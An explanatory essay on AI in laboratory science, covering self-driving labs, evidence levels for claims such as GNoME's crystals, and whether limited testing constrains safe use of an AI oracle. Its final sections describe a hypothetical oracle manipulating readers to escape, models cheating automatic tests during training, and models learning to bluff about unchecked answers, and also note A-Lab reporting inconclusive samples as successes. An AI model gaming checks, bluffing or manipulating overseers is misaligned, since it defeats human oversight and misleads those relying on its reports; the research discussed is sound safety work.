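The plate reader also caused problems. Most plates are designed for biology experiments in water, and some of the battery solvents dissolved the plastic. Condensation on the seals distorted the readings. Once, the robot was slightly misaligned and accidentally picked up the whole plate.

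After the team had solved these problems, buying chemicals became the main limit. The team needed about 150 and had to get more than half from outside suppliers, many of them small. Choosing experiments with a model was only two to three times as efficient as a well-designed random trial, and this advantage shrank as the search went on. The team was still making new finds when it stopped, but they had become too rare to justify the effort.

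New kinds of measurement are hard to automate for the same reason, since somebody has to discover how a method fails before a robot can use it safely. The Argonne team realised that air was leaking into its early plates when it saw control samples lose their colour from the top down. A program given only each well's average colour could have wrongly labelled the molecules unstable.

Obvious faults are easier to handle, but they still need people. Over a year and a half, A-Lab processed 2,455 samples with an average fault rate of about 3.9%. Mechanical problems, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up, caused 89% of the faults. The affected task stops until somebody steps in, while other parts of the laboratory keep running. At night, a graduate student may get an alert and try to fix the problem from bed using the laboratory's cameras.

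By the same figures, short demonstrations seem to overstate the pace a laboratory sustains. A-Lab averaged about 4.5 samples a day over the year and a half, compared with about 21 a day in the 17-day run. The team may have spent much of the longer period building equipment or planning other work, so the difference is not necessarily due to faults. But an organization that expects a self-driving laboratory to clear its backlog should plan around the longer-term average.

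Self-driving laboratories still mostly cannot do animal studies. Recursion's robots work with cells, Ginkgo's study used no living cells, and A-Lab handles powders. At the Innovative Genomics Institute in Berkeley, an automated system isolates gut microbes from cattle but does not handle the animals.

Robertson and colleagues also found that as machines speed up, routine jobs such as refilling supplies, preparing samples, cleaning equipment and disposing of waste increasingly become bottlenecks. These tasks need little skill, but they can raise labour costs and exhaust the staff. Meanwhile, scientists may get less practice at skilled work. Da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) argue in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* that young researchers trained in automated laboratories may never learn to recognise when an instrument has gone wrong. They do not measure this loss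 of skill, but the A-Lab dispute shows why it would matter, because the chemists who found the errors had long experience of reading such patterns.

### Laboratories that build new abilities

Engineers are trying to make automated laboratories less specialised. Ginkgo builds its system from robotic carts that can be rearranged and can operate more than 100 pieces of equipment. Scientists can describe an experiment to the system in plain language. This makes it much easier to run known procedures in a new order, but people must still develop any procedure the equipment does not yet support.

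In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues describe a 2026 system that gives part of that job to AI agents. The agents identify the abilities that an experiment needs but the laboratory lacks. They build a digital model of the equipment from images and documents, write software to control the equipment, and practise each operation in simulation. People must approve physical trials before they start. If a new skill works, the system saves it with the conditions under which it can be reused.

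The researchers demonstrated this by making quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow when light hits them. The agents developed the steps for handling liquids, moving and sealing the plate, and measuring the glow. The experiment used a 96-well plate, had 19 robotic stages and included eight hours at 60 °C. Researchers set the goal and approved the plans.

This impressive demonstration addresses the problem that took the Argonne team so much manual work. But it covers only one kind of experiment, and Bai and colleagues leave for future work whether reusing skills saves engineering time. A robot that has learned to take a measurement may also get it wrong. If an agent sets up a new instrument, somebody should test it on known samples before using it to judge an AI's proposals. Otherwise the laboratory's own results may need checking, with the same risk of shared errors as when one AI model reviews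 another.

### Where the queue moves

How much automation helps depends largely on how directly the measurement answers the question. In the Ginkgo study, the question was how cheaply a mixture could make protein, and an instrument could measure the amount of protein fairly directly. Robots can remove much of the testing shortage for questions like this. A-Lab's measurements were less direct, because somebody had to work out which crystals in a powder had produced its X-ray diffraction pattern. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar et al., 2026) makes the same point about materials research in general, where a result needs interpreting before it counts as evidence.

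Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much the remaining human work limits the speedup. Scientific American reports that A-Lab now works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. If making and measuring samples took 80% of a project's time, and people still did the other 20% at the old speed, the project would go only about 4.8 times as fast. Software that interpreted the easy results and passed the rest to an expert would help, provided it could recognise the hard ones. In its first run, A-Lab reported the four inconclusive samples as successes.

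Repeat testing is the other place where work can pile up. Running a sample again on the same robot is easy, but confirming a hit requires a second method. A laboratory can automate that method too if it is well understood. Doing so would shorten the queue for confirmation but lengthen the one for animal studies or clinical trials.

The laboratory in the earlier example has 5,750 filtered proposals a year, of which 800 are correct. It can run 500 first assays and confirm 25 hits a year. If it bought robots to test all 5,750, using an assay that finds every correct proposal but also passes 5% of the wrong ones, it would get about 1,050 hits, and about three-quarters of them would be real. After one year, about 1,020 hits would be waiting for confirmation, instead of 5,250 proposals waiting for a first test. The queue would be much shorter and a much larger share of it would be correct, but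 at 25 confirmations a year, the laboratory would still need about 41 years to clear it.

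## What evidence should come before an announced discovery

The A-Lab dispute was partly about the word "new", which the team later said had meant new to its prediction software. "Discovered" causes even more trouble. People use it for anything from a good score in a computer to a drug that works in patients. A scale with six levels separates these claims:

| Level | What the claim asserts | What could still be wrong |
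|---|---|---|
| 1. Predicted | A model rates the proposal highly | The model may be mistaken |
| 2. Supported by calculation | A calculation from physics or chemistry agrees | The calculation may leave out something important |
| 3. Made or observed once | A team made the thing or saw the effect | Chance, contamination or a faulty measurement may explain the result |
| 4. Confirmed by a second method | A measurement with different weaknesses agrees | The team may have made a mistake that affects both measurements |
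| 5. Reproduced by another team | People with other equipment got the same result | The result may not matter outside the laboratory |
| 6. Shown to be useful | The thing does its job where people would use it | It may be too expensive, or harmful in the long run |

Most people who hear that a laboratory has discovered a material probably assume somebody has made it, which is at least level 3. In drug screening, a first hit is at level 3 and a confirmed hit is at level 4 or 5.

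A level applies to one claim. The claim that a drug kills cancer cells in a dish may be at level 4 while the claim that it treats cancer is at level 1. Claims can also skip levels. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, so the claim that it was useful was at level 6 while the explanation was still a guess.

### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

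In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystals found by GNoME, an AI system that predicts which arrangements of atoms are stable. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) called this "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge".

GNoME generated candidates by altering known crystals and trying chemical formulas. A neural network predicted each candidate's stability, and the team checked the predictions with density functional theory, a standard way of calculating a crystal's energy from quantum physics. They then used the results to train the network for the next round. According to the announcement, the system's "discovery rate" rose from under 10% to over 80%. A discovery here is a prediction that the calculation supported, which is level 2.

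A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds containing the same atoms has lower energy. All 2.2 million GNoME crystals passed this test against previously known compounds. When the team also compared them with one another, only about 380,000 still passed. By GNoME's own calculations, the other 83% would have lower energy as a mixture that includes other crystals on the list.

Such crystals may still exist. Diamond has slightly higher energy than graphite, but it turns into graphite too slowly to matter in practice. And a crystal that passes the test may be impossible to make, because every practical recipe produces something else.

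The 800-year figure seems to come from comparing GNoME with earlier calculations. Merchant and Cubuk say computational methods helped to find 28,000 materials in the previous decade, and at that rate finding 2.2 million would take 786 years. As far as the announcement indicates, nobody had made most of those 28,000 either.

The best laboratory evidence in the announcement came from a literature search, which found that other teams had independently made 736 of the crystals. Merchant and Cubuk said this showed that the predictions "accurately reflect reality". The matches show that GNoME can predict real crystals, but they don't give a success rate, because chemists rarely publish failures. The 736 could have come from 800 attempts or 80,000. Chemists also tend to attempt compounds they expect to be able to make, so these were probably easier to make than average.

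Chemists would have learned much more from a random audit of 300 of the crystals, with every failure reported.

Other organizations described the result differently. Berkeley Lab (2023), which worked with Google DeepMind, wrote of 380,000 crystals that the researchers "predict are stable". Silicon Republic's *DeepMind discovers millions of potential materials using AI* (2023), published one day after the announcement, had a careful headline, but its text said that researchers had used the AI model to create 736 new materials. Those researchers had in fact worked independently, and their materials matched the model's predictions.

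### What two chemists found in the list

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined some of the compounds GNoME had proposed. They argued that an important prediction should be credible (the compound could be made), novel (it is more than a trivial variation on a known one) and useful (there is some sign that it would have a function). They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three tests, and concluded that GNoME had produced "a list of proposed compounds" and no new materials.

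Some of the entries would have little use even if the predictions were right. More than 18,000 of the 384,870 supposedly stable compounds contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in tiny quantities. A ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, which brings the total to about 11% of the list.

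Other entries looked chemically wrong. One compound of terbium, samarium and fluorine contained whole fluorine molecules, some of which linked the metal atoms together. No known fluoride does this. Many more entries, like A-Lab's targets, had an ordered arrangement of metals that would almost certainly be disordered in a real crystal. The calculations treat crystals as if they were at absolute zero, so they ignore the tendency towards disorder at the temperatures where chemists make them.

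The strongest evidence for this objection comes from GNoME's whole list. Artificial ordering makes crystals less symmetrical. The two most common symmetry types among known crystals each account for about 8% of them, but for only 1.6% and 0.7% of GNoME's. A flaw in the method is a more likely explanation than a large number of undiscovered crystals with low symmetry.

Cheetham and Seshadri's spot checks are weaker evidence. They examined the first 250 entries in a smaller public archive, which is not a random sample, and ten random entries from the full list. All ten had essentially the same structures as known compounds, with different elements. With a random sample that small, up to 26% of the list, or about 100,000 crystals, could still have new structures. The two chemists expected the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds. They also thought the underlying approach was sound,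 and one of the ten, a new combination of metals in a well-known alloy structure, impressed them.

Google DeepMind told 404 Media (2024), "We stand by all claims made in Google DeepMind's GNoME paper." It pointed to hundreds of crystals other scientists had made, and said it had deliberately put different elements into known structures. The second point is reasonable, since chemists find many useful compounds this way. But the reply, as 404 Media reports it, does not address the problem of disorder.

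Much of the disagreement disappears once each claim is assigned a level. GNoME's calculations are at level 2, and Cheetham and Seshadri do not deny that they produced the reported results. They object to the word "material", which they would reserve for a compound with a demonstrated function, close to level 6. A reader of the announcement's headline could easily have assumed the claim was at level 6.

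A long list at level 2 may not be what chemists need most. Leslie Schoop, one of A-Lab's critics, told 404 Media that about 50,000 inorganic crystals were already known and that chemists knew the properties of only a fraction of them. Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that data in the field are too scarce, and synthesis too complicated, for AI to turn predictions into real materials without deep chemical insight.

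The list has helped with some experiments, though. In a presentation for Google DeepMind, Aykol (2024) describes how Miura and colleagues used GNoME's predicted stabilities to guide their synthesis of new four-element chlorides. Because the list helped chemists make these few compounds, they are better evidence of its value than the 736 made without it.

### Drugs that worked in lab-grown liver tissue

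An experiment supported Co-Scientist's liver-fibrosis result from the start, so the result began higher on the scale. In February 2025, Gottweis and Natarajan announced in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* that all the treatments the system had suggested showed "promising activity". The statement was a graph caption that did not list the drugs.

The full results were more mixed. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that Co-Scientist suggested three kinds of target, and the team tested five drugs against them. Vorinostat, a cancer drug, reduced scarring, and so did three drugs that block a protein called BRD4. The fifth drug, aimed at the remaining target, did not reduce scarring and was toxic to the cells. The February graph may have left out the fifth drug, or the team may not have finished testing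 it. Outsiders had to wait 74 days for that drug's result, until Guan, Inchai and colleagues (2025) posted a preprint of the paper.

The team grew human stem cells into tiny pieces of liver-like tissue and added a protein that triggers scarring. They had engineered the cells to glow when they made collagen, the main ingredient of scars, so less glow meant less scarring. They also stained the tissue to show the collagen itself. The claim that vorinostat reduces scarring in this tissue is therefore at level 4.

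The claim that vorinostat treats liver fibrosis in people is much lower on the scale. The team added each drug at the same time as the scarring trigger, so the experiment mostly tested whether the drug prevents scars, but patients usually have scars already. The tissue also lacked immune cells, which are important in many liver diseases. Tissue in a dish can't show whether a safe dose would reach the liver or how the drug would affect the rest of the body. Guan and colleagues note that many drugs for liver fibrosis have looked promising in the laboratory and then failed in trials.

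Vorinostat also has support from earlier studies, which found that it reduced liver scarring in rodents. This makes Co-Scientist's suggestion less original but more likely to be right, which matters more to patients.

Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) says vorinostat blocked 91% of "a damage response that can drive liver scarring". In the paper, the 91% refers to changes that the scarring trigger caused near 636 genes in chromatin, the packaging around DNA. A hurried reader could take it to mean 91% less scarring. The BRD4 drug prevented only 43% of these chromatin changes but blocked scarring too, so the figure is a poor measure of how well a drug prevents scars.

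In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) call their validation "preliminary" and warn that strong results in cells do not guarantee success in patients. For example, binimetinib, one of the drugs they tested, stopped three of four types of leukaemia cell from growing at very low doses. But in an earlier phase II trial, it had done little by itself for patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, which may work better but is still a prediction.

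Even this paper has a caption saying that laboratory experiments "verified" all of Co-Scientist's hypotheses, although the text reports that three of five leukaemia drugs worked in one round of tests and one of three in another. "Verified" may have meant "tested", but few readers would take it that way.

### Ideas that scored well before anyone tried them

Experts often praise an AI's ideas before anybody has tested them. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether such praise was accurate. Experts in an earlier study by their group had rated an AI's research ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers, so they paid 43 researchers to carry out some of those ideas.

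All the ideas were ways to prompt language models, for example to reduce bias or improve factual accuracy. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. The AI was an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

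| Average score out of 10 | 24 AI ideas, before | 24 AI ideas, after | 19 human ideas, before | 19 human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but they finished lower on all of them. Their scores fell significantly more, by about 2 points overall compared with 0.6 for the human ideas. The final difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

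Before the experiments, reviewers tended to assume that a method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Afterwards, reviewers could see whether the method beat simpler ones, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that hardly anyone had mentioned earlier.

Six of the AI ideas also called for recruiting people to judge the results, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. The plan to use native speakers had been a large part of at least one idea's appeal. Leaving out all six ideas did not change the main result.

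Effort may explain a little of the gap, because researchers spent about 94 hours on the average AI idea and 113 on the average human one. But reviewers gave the two groups almost identical scores for code quality and for how faithfully the researchers followed the idea.

Scores given before the experiments were mostly weak predictors of scores given afterwards. The AI ideas that most excited reviewers beforehand even tended to excite them less once they saw the results. A funder who picked the most exciting AI ideas from this set would have done no better than by choosing at random, and possibly worse.

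Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so their ideas may hold up much better. Prompting techniques are also only a small part of science. Reviewers may still struggle, though, because a better model can also write more persuasive proposals. Praise given before a test belongs at level 1, even when it comes from experts.

Testing these ideas was fairly cheap. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, the average project cost about $2,700 in pay. The Assay Guidance Manual's estimate for confirming one drug project's hits is nearly 200 times that amount.

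### Standards in other fields

Particle physicists normally claim a discovery only at five sigma, which means that if there were no new particle, chance alone would produce a signal at least that strong about once in 3.5 million tries. They use the word "evidence" for a three-sigma result, which chance would produce about once in 740 tries. The stricter standard is better suited to testing long lists of candidates. In tests of 2.2 million worthless candidates, chance would produce about 3,000 false successes at three sigma and, on average, fewer than one at five.

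A five-sigma result can still come from faulty equipment. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, with a significance of about six sigma. The main cause was a badly connected fibre-optic cable. Another experiment in the same underground laboratory then measured a speed consistent with that of light. OPERA's result was extremely precise, but it was at level 3 on the scale.

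Since 1994, a blind contest called CASP has compared predicted protein structures with experimental ones every two years. The organizers release the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have measured, or soon will, but have not published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors score them. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold's success in 2020, it could cite a test it had not designed, with answers it had not seen. That result was much stronger support for a general claim about a model than GNoME's 736 matches. In a similar contest for crystals, chemists could register each compound before trying to make it, so that failures would count too.

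Drug developers test a medicine for safety in a small group, then look for signs of benefit in a larger one, and finally compare it with existing treatment or a placebo in hundreds or thousands of patients. Each of these phases is numbered, so an investor who reads "phase II" knows that the drug may well fail. Leading medical journals also require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone, which makes it harder to hide a bad result.

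Chemistry journals usually ask for measurements that establish the identity and purity of each new compound, often by more than one method. The standard for a compound that someone claims to have made is therefore about level 4. Calculated crystals are exempt because there is no sample to measure. A team with a good model can therefore publish hundreds of thousands of them without the measurements a chemist might need to publish one new compound.

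Research funders have begun to respond to AI, mostly by trying to control the surge in applications. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has refused applications substantially written by AI and limited each scientist to six applications a year. Google DeepMind notes that the UK's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants. DeepMind also supports "Human-AI Interaction Cards", which are short records of the prompts and outputs behind a scientific insight. Many journals require authors to disclose their use of AI.

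These measures help establish who did the thinking, but they set no level of evidence for the result. An idea needs the same tests whether it came from a person or an AI. Disclosure would help readers more if it also covered how many proposals the AI made, how many the team tested and how many of those failed. "Two of three targets worked" means something quite different if the AI suggested three hundred targets rather than three.

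### Announcing early

Announcing a result early lets other people test it. Google DeepMind released the predicted structures of its 380,000 most stable crystals, and within about four months two outside chemists had found serious problems. If the company had kept the list private until somebody had made every crystal, nobody outside could have corrected or used it. OPERA's physicists also announced their result early and asked others to look for a mistake.

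An early announcement also records who had an idea first. Without that record, scientists who need a year to test a proposal have reason to keep it secret, and two laboratories may spend that year on the same experiment.

Overstated claims may attract attention and money and then turn out to be wrong. A company can attract investors with a result at level 2, and a university may hire people to work on it. The amount of money involved is hard to measure, but the time is easier to estimate. If a chemist needed ten minutes to judge each of GNoME's 384,870 stable entries, the whole list would take more than 30 years of full-time work. Overstated claims can also discourage useful experiments, because a student who makes a crystal for the first time may get little credit if a company has already announced it as a discovery.

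Most of these costs come from the wording, so teams could announce early and state the level of evidence:

| Result | Wording in the announcement | Wording with the level of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GNoME | "Millions of new materials discovered" | Calculations suggest that 380,000 new crystals are stable. Most are untested. |
| Co-Scientist's liver drugs | "All treatments suggested by AI co-scientist show promising activity" | Drugs against two of three suggested targets reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. Nobody has yet tested them on patients with liver fibrosis. |

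The second versions would attract fewer readers, but they preserve priority and give other scientists everything they need to decide what to test. They also make clear how a result can be used. A list at level 2 is enough to help a chemist choose what to make next, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs evidence from patients.

Researchers could wait to say "discovered" until level 4, when a second method has confirmed that the thing exists or the effect is real. This would be close to existing practice in chemistry. Researchers in some fields would want to wait for level 5, especially where an experiment is easy to get wrong.

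Labels would not prevent every error. Silicon Republic's article got the 736 wrong even though its headline said "potential materials". Teams would also grade their own work, perhaps generously. A-Lab's team believed that its X-ray patterns put its compounds at level 3, but outside chemists disagreed. A label should therefore come with the data behind it, so that a journal or a rival can challenge it. Somebody also has to keep the label up to date, which nobody has done for the archived summary of the A-Lab paper.

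## Does checking capacity limit the safe use of an oracle?

Suppose a very capable oracle answers 100,000 questions a year for a laboratory that can run only 500 tests. Honest labels would remind the laboratory that nearly all of these answers are untested, but it would still have to decide which ones to use. According to one argument, the number of tests sets the limit:

1. The oracle's answers may be wrong, and some may be deliberately misleading.
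2. People cannot tell the good answers from the bad ones by reading them.
3. Only a physical check can separate them.
4. The laboratory can run only a limited number of checks.
5. Therefore, the number of answers it can safely act on is at most its capacity divided by the checks each answer needs.

As a formula:

answers safe to act on per year ≤ tests per year ÷ tests per answer

If one test settles each answer, the laboratory can check 500 answers a year, or 0.5% of what the oracle produces. If each answer needs three tests, it can check about 167. If 80% of the answers are right and each needs one test, the laboratory has 400 usable answers after a year, while about 79,600 other correct ones remain untested. This is the measurability gap of Catalini and colleagues at the scale of a single laboratory.

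The argument applies even to an oracle that only makes honest mistakes, but it assumes that people are poor judges of what they read. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) claims that researchers can tell whether a current language model's answer is supported or invented only by redoing the work. That is a little too strong, since Cheetham and Seshadri spotted chemically implausible fluorides on GNoME's list without doing an experiment. But reading is mostly useful for rejecting answers. An answer with no visible fault may still be wrong, and a more capable oracle will probably leave fewer visible faults.

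### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

The laboratory could avoid this limit if the oracle had a reason to be accurate even when nobody tests its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a design called the counterfactual oracle, which is intended to provide that reason. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, cares only about its reward, and could write at least one message that would persuade its readers to release it, after which it would get the highest possible reward.

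The design works like this:

1. People ask a question whose answer they can later measure, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers. A random draw then decides whether anyone will see the answer, with a small chance that the system hides it.
3. If people are going to see the answer, the system first shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero.
4. If the system hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer and pays a reward for accuracy.

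The oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers, and its best strategy is to answer as if nobody will read it.

The reward also has to favor honest probabilities over bold guesses. One that does so is:

reward for a hidden answer = 1 − (outcome − answer)²

Suppose an oracle is asked whether a drug will pass a trial, where 1 means it passes and 0 means it fails, and the true chance of passing is 70%. The average reward is 0.79 for an answer of 0.7, 0.70 for an overconfident answer of 1, and 0.75 for a noncommittal 0.5. If the system hides only 0.5% of answers, each average shrinks to 0.5% of its size, but 0.7 is still the best answer, as it would be if the system hid one answer in a billion.

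### Why the design still needs real tests

Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of an oracle asked whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to give a useful answer only if, whenever the system hides its answer, someone tries the treatment and the result reaches the reward system. If a hospital saved money by testing the treatment on cells instead, the oracle would predict the treatment's effect on cells.

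The laboratory's capacity therefore limits how often the system can hide an answer. With 500 tests a year for 100,000 questions, it can hide at most 0.5% of the answers, or about 0.17% if each needs three tests. The rate should be slightly lower, because the number of hidden answers varies by chance. If each answer needs one test, a rate of 0.45% would hide an average of 450 answers a year, and the laboratory would run out of tests in about one year in a hundred.

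The laboratory also has to do without the answers that the system hides. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might predict this and base its answer on a world in which people read the second oracle's reply. Losing an answer matters little if the question names a treatment, since the test shows whether that treatment works.

The design fits open-ended requests less well. If people ask for a new molecule, the system has to make and test it without anyone seeing it. A self-driving laboratory might manage this, but the hidden answer would then affect the world through the robots, and the safety argument depends on it having no effect. An oracle that is clever enough might design a molecule that causes a false reading on the measuring instrument. It would be safer to have chemists list compounds and ask the oracle how likely each one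 is to work.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a different way to remove the motive for manipulating the outside world. The AI works in a sealed room with a human operator and receives all its rewards for the session before the door opens, so nothing it causes outside can raise its reward. However, the operator can't run a clinical trial in the room. A cancer researcher who asked this AI for a treatment would have to reward the most convincing proposal and test it afterwards, so the design would not reduce the number of tests needed.

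### Ideal and trained oracles

The laboratory's capacity hardly matters for an ideal reward-maximizer that earns rewards only from hidden answers. Any positive chance of a test gives the system a reason to be accurate, so 500 tests would be enough for 100,000 questions or 100 million. People could rely on its stated probabilities without testing each answer, though treatments correctly given a 70% chance of success would still fail 30% of the time.

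Capacity matters again if the oracle has even a slight interest in anything else. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point when the system tests it and a misleading one earns nothing, but the oracle also gains g points whenever somebody reads a misleading answer. If ε is the chance of a test, misleading people pays when:

g > ε ÷ (1 − ε)

If the laboratory can test 0.5% of the answers, a gain of just over 0.005 points is enough to tempt the oracle. If it could test 10%, the gain would have to exceed 0.11 points. More tests can therefore outweigh a stronger temptation, even for an oracle that calculates perfectly.

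A trained oracle learns only from the answers that somebody tests. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit unless the public saw its prediction. In that case, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 70% of the fixed figure plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6.

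The network learned only from the hidden predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. Its public predictions stayed wrong because it was predicting what would have happened if nobody had read them. Nothing in its training pushed it towards 10.5, the self-fulfilling prediction for that company. Chemists can mostly ignore this problem, since a molecule does not change when somebody reads a prediction about it. The experiment provides little evidence about manipulation, though, because such a simple network could not have planned any.

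Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the same design in machine learning terms. The developer keeps training the oracle on a random selection of the questions people ask it, and establishes the right answers without letting the oracle influence them. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains why the developer should select the questions after the oracle has answered. If the oracle can't predict which answers people will check, it can't distinguish those questions from the rest, so if it behaves well on the checked questions, it must also behave well on the others.

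This is a strong guarantee about overall behavior, but like any random audit, the tests can still miss rare questions. If 100 of the 100,000 questions concern doses for newborn babies, a laboratory that tests 0.5% of all answers has a 61% chance of testing none of these in a year. An ideal reward-maximizer would still answer them carefully in case they were tested. But if none were tested, a trained oracle would have received no feedback on them and would have to rely on what it had learned from other questions.

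Dai also lists problems that random selection does not solve. Training may produce a system with some goal other than accuracy on the current question. The oracle may perform badly, perhaps dangerously, while it adjusts to a new kind of question. A commenter on the post adds that several groups might each run a counterfactual oracle with separate random draws. When one group hid its oracle's prediction, the others might publish theirs, so the oracles could learn to make predictions that fulfil one another.

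### How many tests a trained system needs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested how well partial checks discourage cheating during training. They used small language models and tasks where a model could fool an automatic test. At the start of the main programming experiment, about a quarter of the model's answers were cheats. The researchers ran a stronger test on about a third of the answers that had passed the first one, and penalized each cheat they found.

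Choosing answers for the stronger test at random did not stop the cheating. By the end of training, 36% to 56% of answers were cheats, compared with 53% when nobody ran the stronger test. When the researchers instead spent the same budget on the problems where the fewest attempts had passed, cheating fell almost to zero within about ten training steps in all three runs. This method used only about half as many of the stronger tests as random selection. It worked because the training method compares attempts at the same problem, so it reinforces a cheat most when the other attempts fail.

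The targeted method still worked when the researchers checked 20% of the passing answers, but when they checked only 10%, more than 40% of answers remained cheats. In a single run, they got 10% to work by making each correction about three times as strong. A calculation at the starting point correctly predicted the outcome of 33 of 39 runs.

These results do not show that an ideal reward-maximizer would behave better. In the programming task, a pass earned 3.5 points, an honest failure 0.5 and a detected cheat −2.5. With a one-in-three chance of detection, cheating earned about 1.5 points on average. An ideal reward-maximizer would therefore cheat on every problem it could not solve, unless the chance of detection was above one half. The counterfactual oracle avoids this incentive by giving no reward for untested answers, which leaves it very few answers to learn from.

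Training may also remove only the kinds of cheating that the tests find. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that a change that makes the audited cheats less likely need not make other cheats less likely. It also derives conditions under which the share of cheats among all answers does fall.

Li and colleagues used small models, followed them for only 40 training steps and had a stronger test that was easy to run and reliable, so a laboratory can't assume the same percentages would work for its oracle. But the experiments are good evidence that testing with "any positive probability" is not enough for a trained system, and that the choice of answers to test can matter as much as how many are tested.

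### When a good record misleads

A track record can justify acting on untested answers, which is the most important exception to the 500-answer limit. For example, if 500 randomly chosen answers were tested and none failed, the failure rate would be below about 0.6% with 95% confidence.

The oracle's record on tested questions is useful only if the oracle is as reliable on the untested ones. Suppose 2,000 of the questions are about effects that take ten years to appear, and the laboratory replaces any of these in its sample with a question it can test within a year. The oracle could get all 2,000 wrong without any of these errors appearing in its record. This could happen because it never had feedback on such questions, or because its training rewarded convincing answers where nobody could check.

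*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows how training can teach a model to bluff. In one task, a model judged whether a short program was correct. If it answered "buggy", it had to give an input on which the program failed, and it earned a reward only if a checker confirmed the failure. If it answered "correct", it earned a reward without any check, so it could always earn a reward by bluffing that a buggy program was correct.

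This reward imitates a real difficulty, since tests can show that a program is wrong but can't show that it is right. A simple comparison predicts when honesty should survive:

success rate × reward for a confirmed bug ÷ reward for an unchecked "correct" > 1

One model gave a valid failing input in 73.5% of its attempts before this training, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct". Bottman and Oblomkov tried seven combinations of model and task, with tasks that also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended in widespread bluffing. In six of the seven combinations, runs far enough below the threshold ended that way. Some runs just below it recovered because the model got better at finding real evidence before bluffing took over.

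A much larger reward for honesty is not a complete solution either. At three times the threshold, two models labeled about half of the correct programs as buggy.

Drug safety has a similar imbalance, because an animal test can show that a compound is toxic but not that it is safe for everyone. If training rewarded the answer "safe" whenever nobody had found harm, an oracle could learn to give that answer most confidently about the compounds that are hardest to test. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately chose rewards that could produce bluffing, so their experiments do not show that existing scientific models bluff.

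They also found a possible way to detect bluffing without a physical test. In one of the logic tasks, a simple detector fitted to the model's internal activity before training could still read the right answer after the model had begun to bluff. If this works for larger systems, laboratories could use such detectors to decide which answers to test first, though the detectors would not catch an oracle's honest mistakes.

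### Why one answer may not need one test

The limit of 500 applies only if each answer uses up at least one laboratory test, and often it doesn't. Formal proofs need no laboratory tests, and in October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, many of them with such proofs. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science* proposes extending formal proof to experimental science. Researchers would translate their claims and data into a formal language, and a person would approve each assumption that the AI added. This could remove many errors of reasoning, but somebody would still have to test the assumptions. If a proof assumes that cells in a dish respond like a human liver, its conclusion can be wrong even if its logic is perfect.

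One physical test can sometimes cover many answers. Suppose 1,000 answers recommend different drugs that all block the same protein, on the theory that this reduces scarring. A good experiment showing that the protein plays no role in scarring would rule out all 1,000. If the experiment supported the theory, the laboratory would still have to find out which drugs block the protein at a safe dose. Shared mechanisms therefore often save more tests when the oracle is wrong than when it is right. In the docking search by Lyu and colleagues, for example, one misplaced hydrogen atom explained why nearly all of the top 100 candidates were false.

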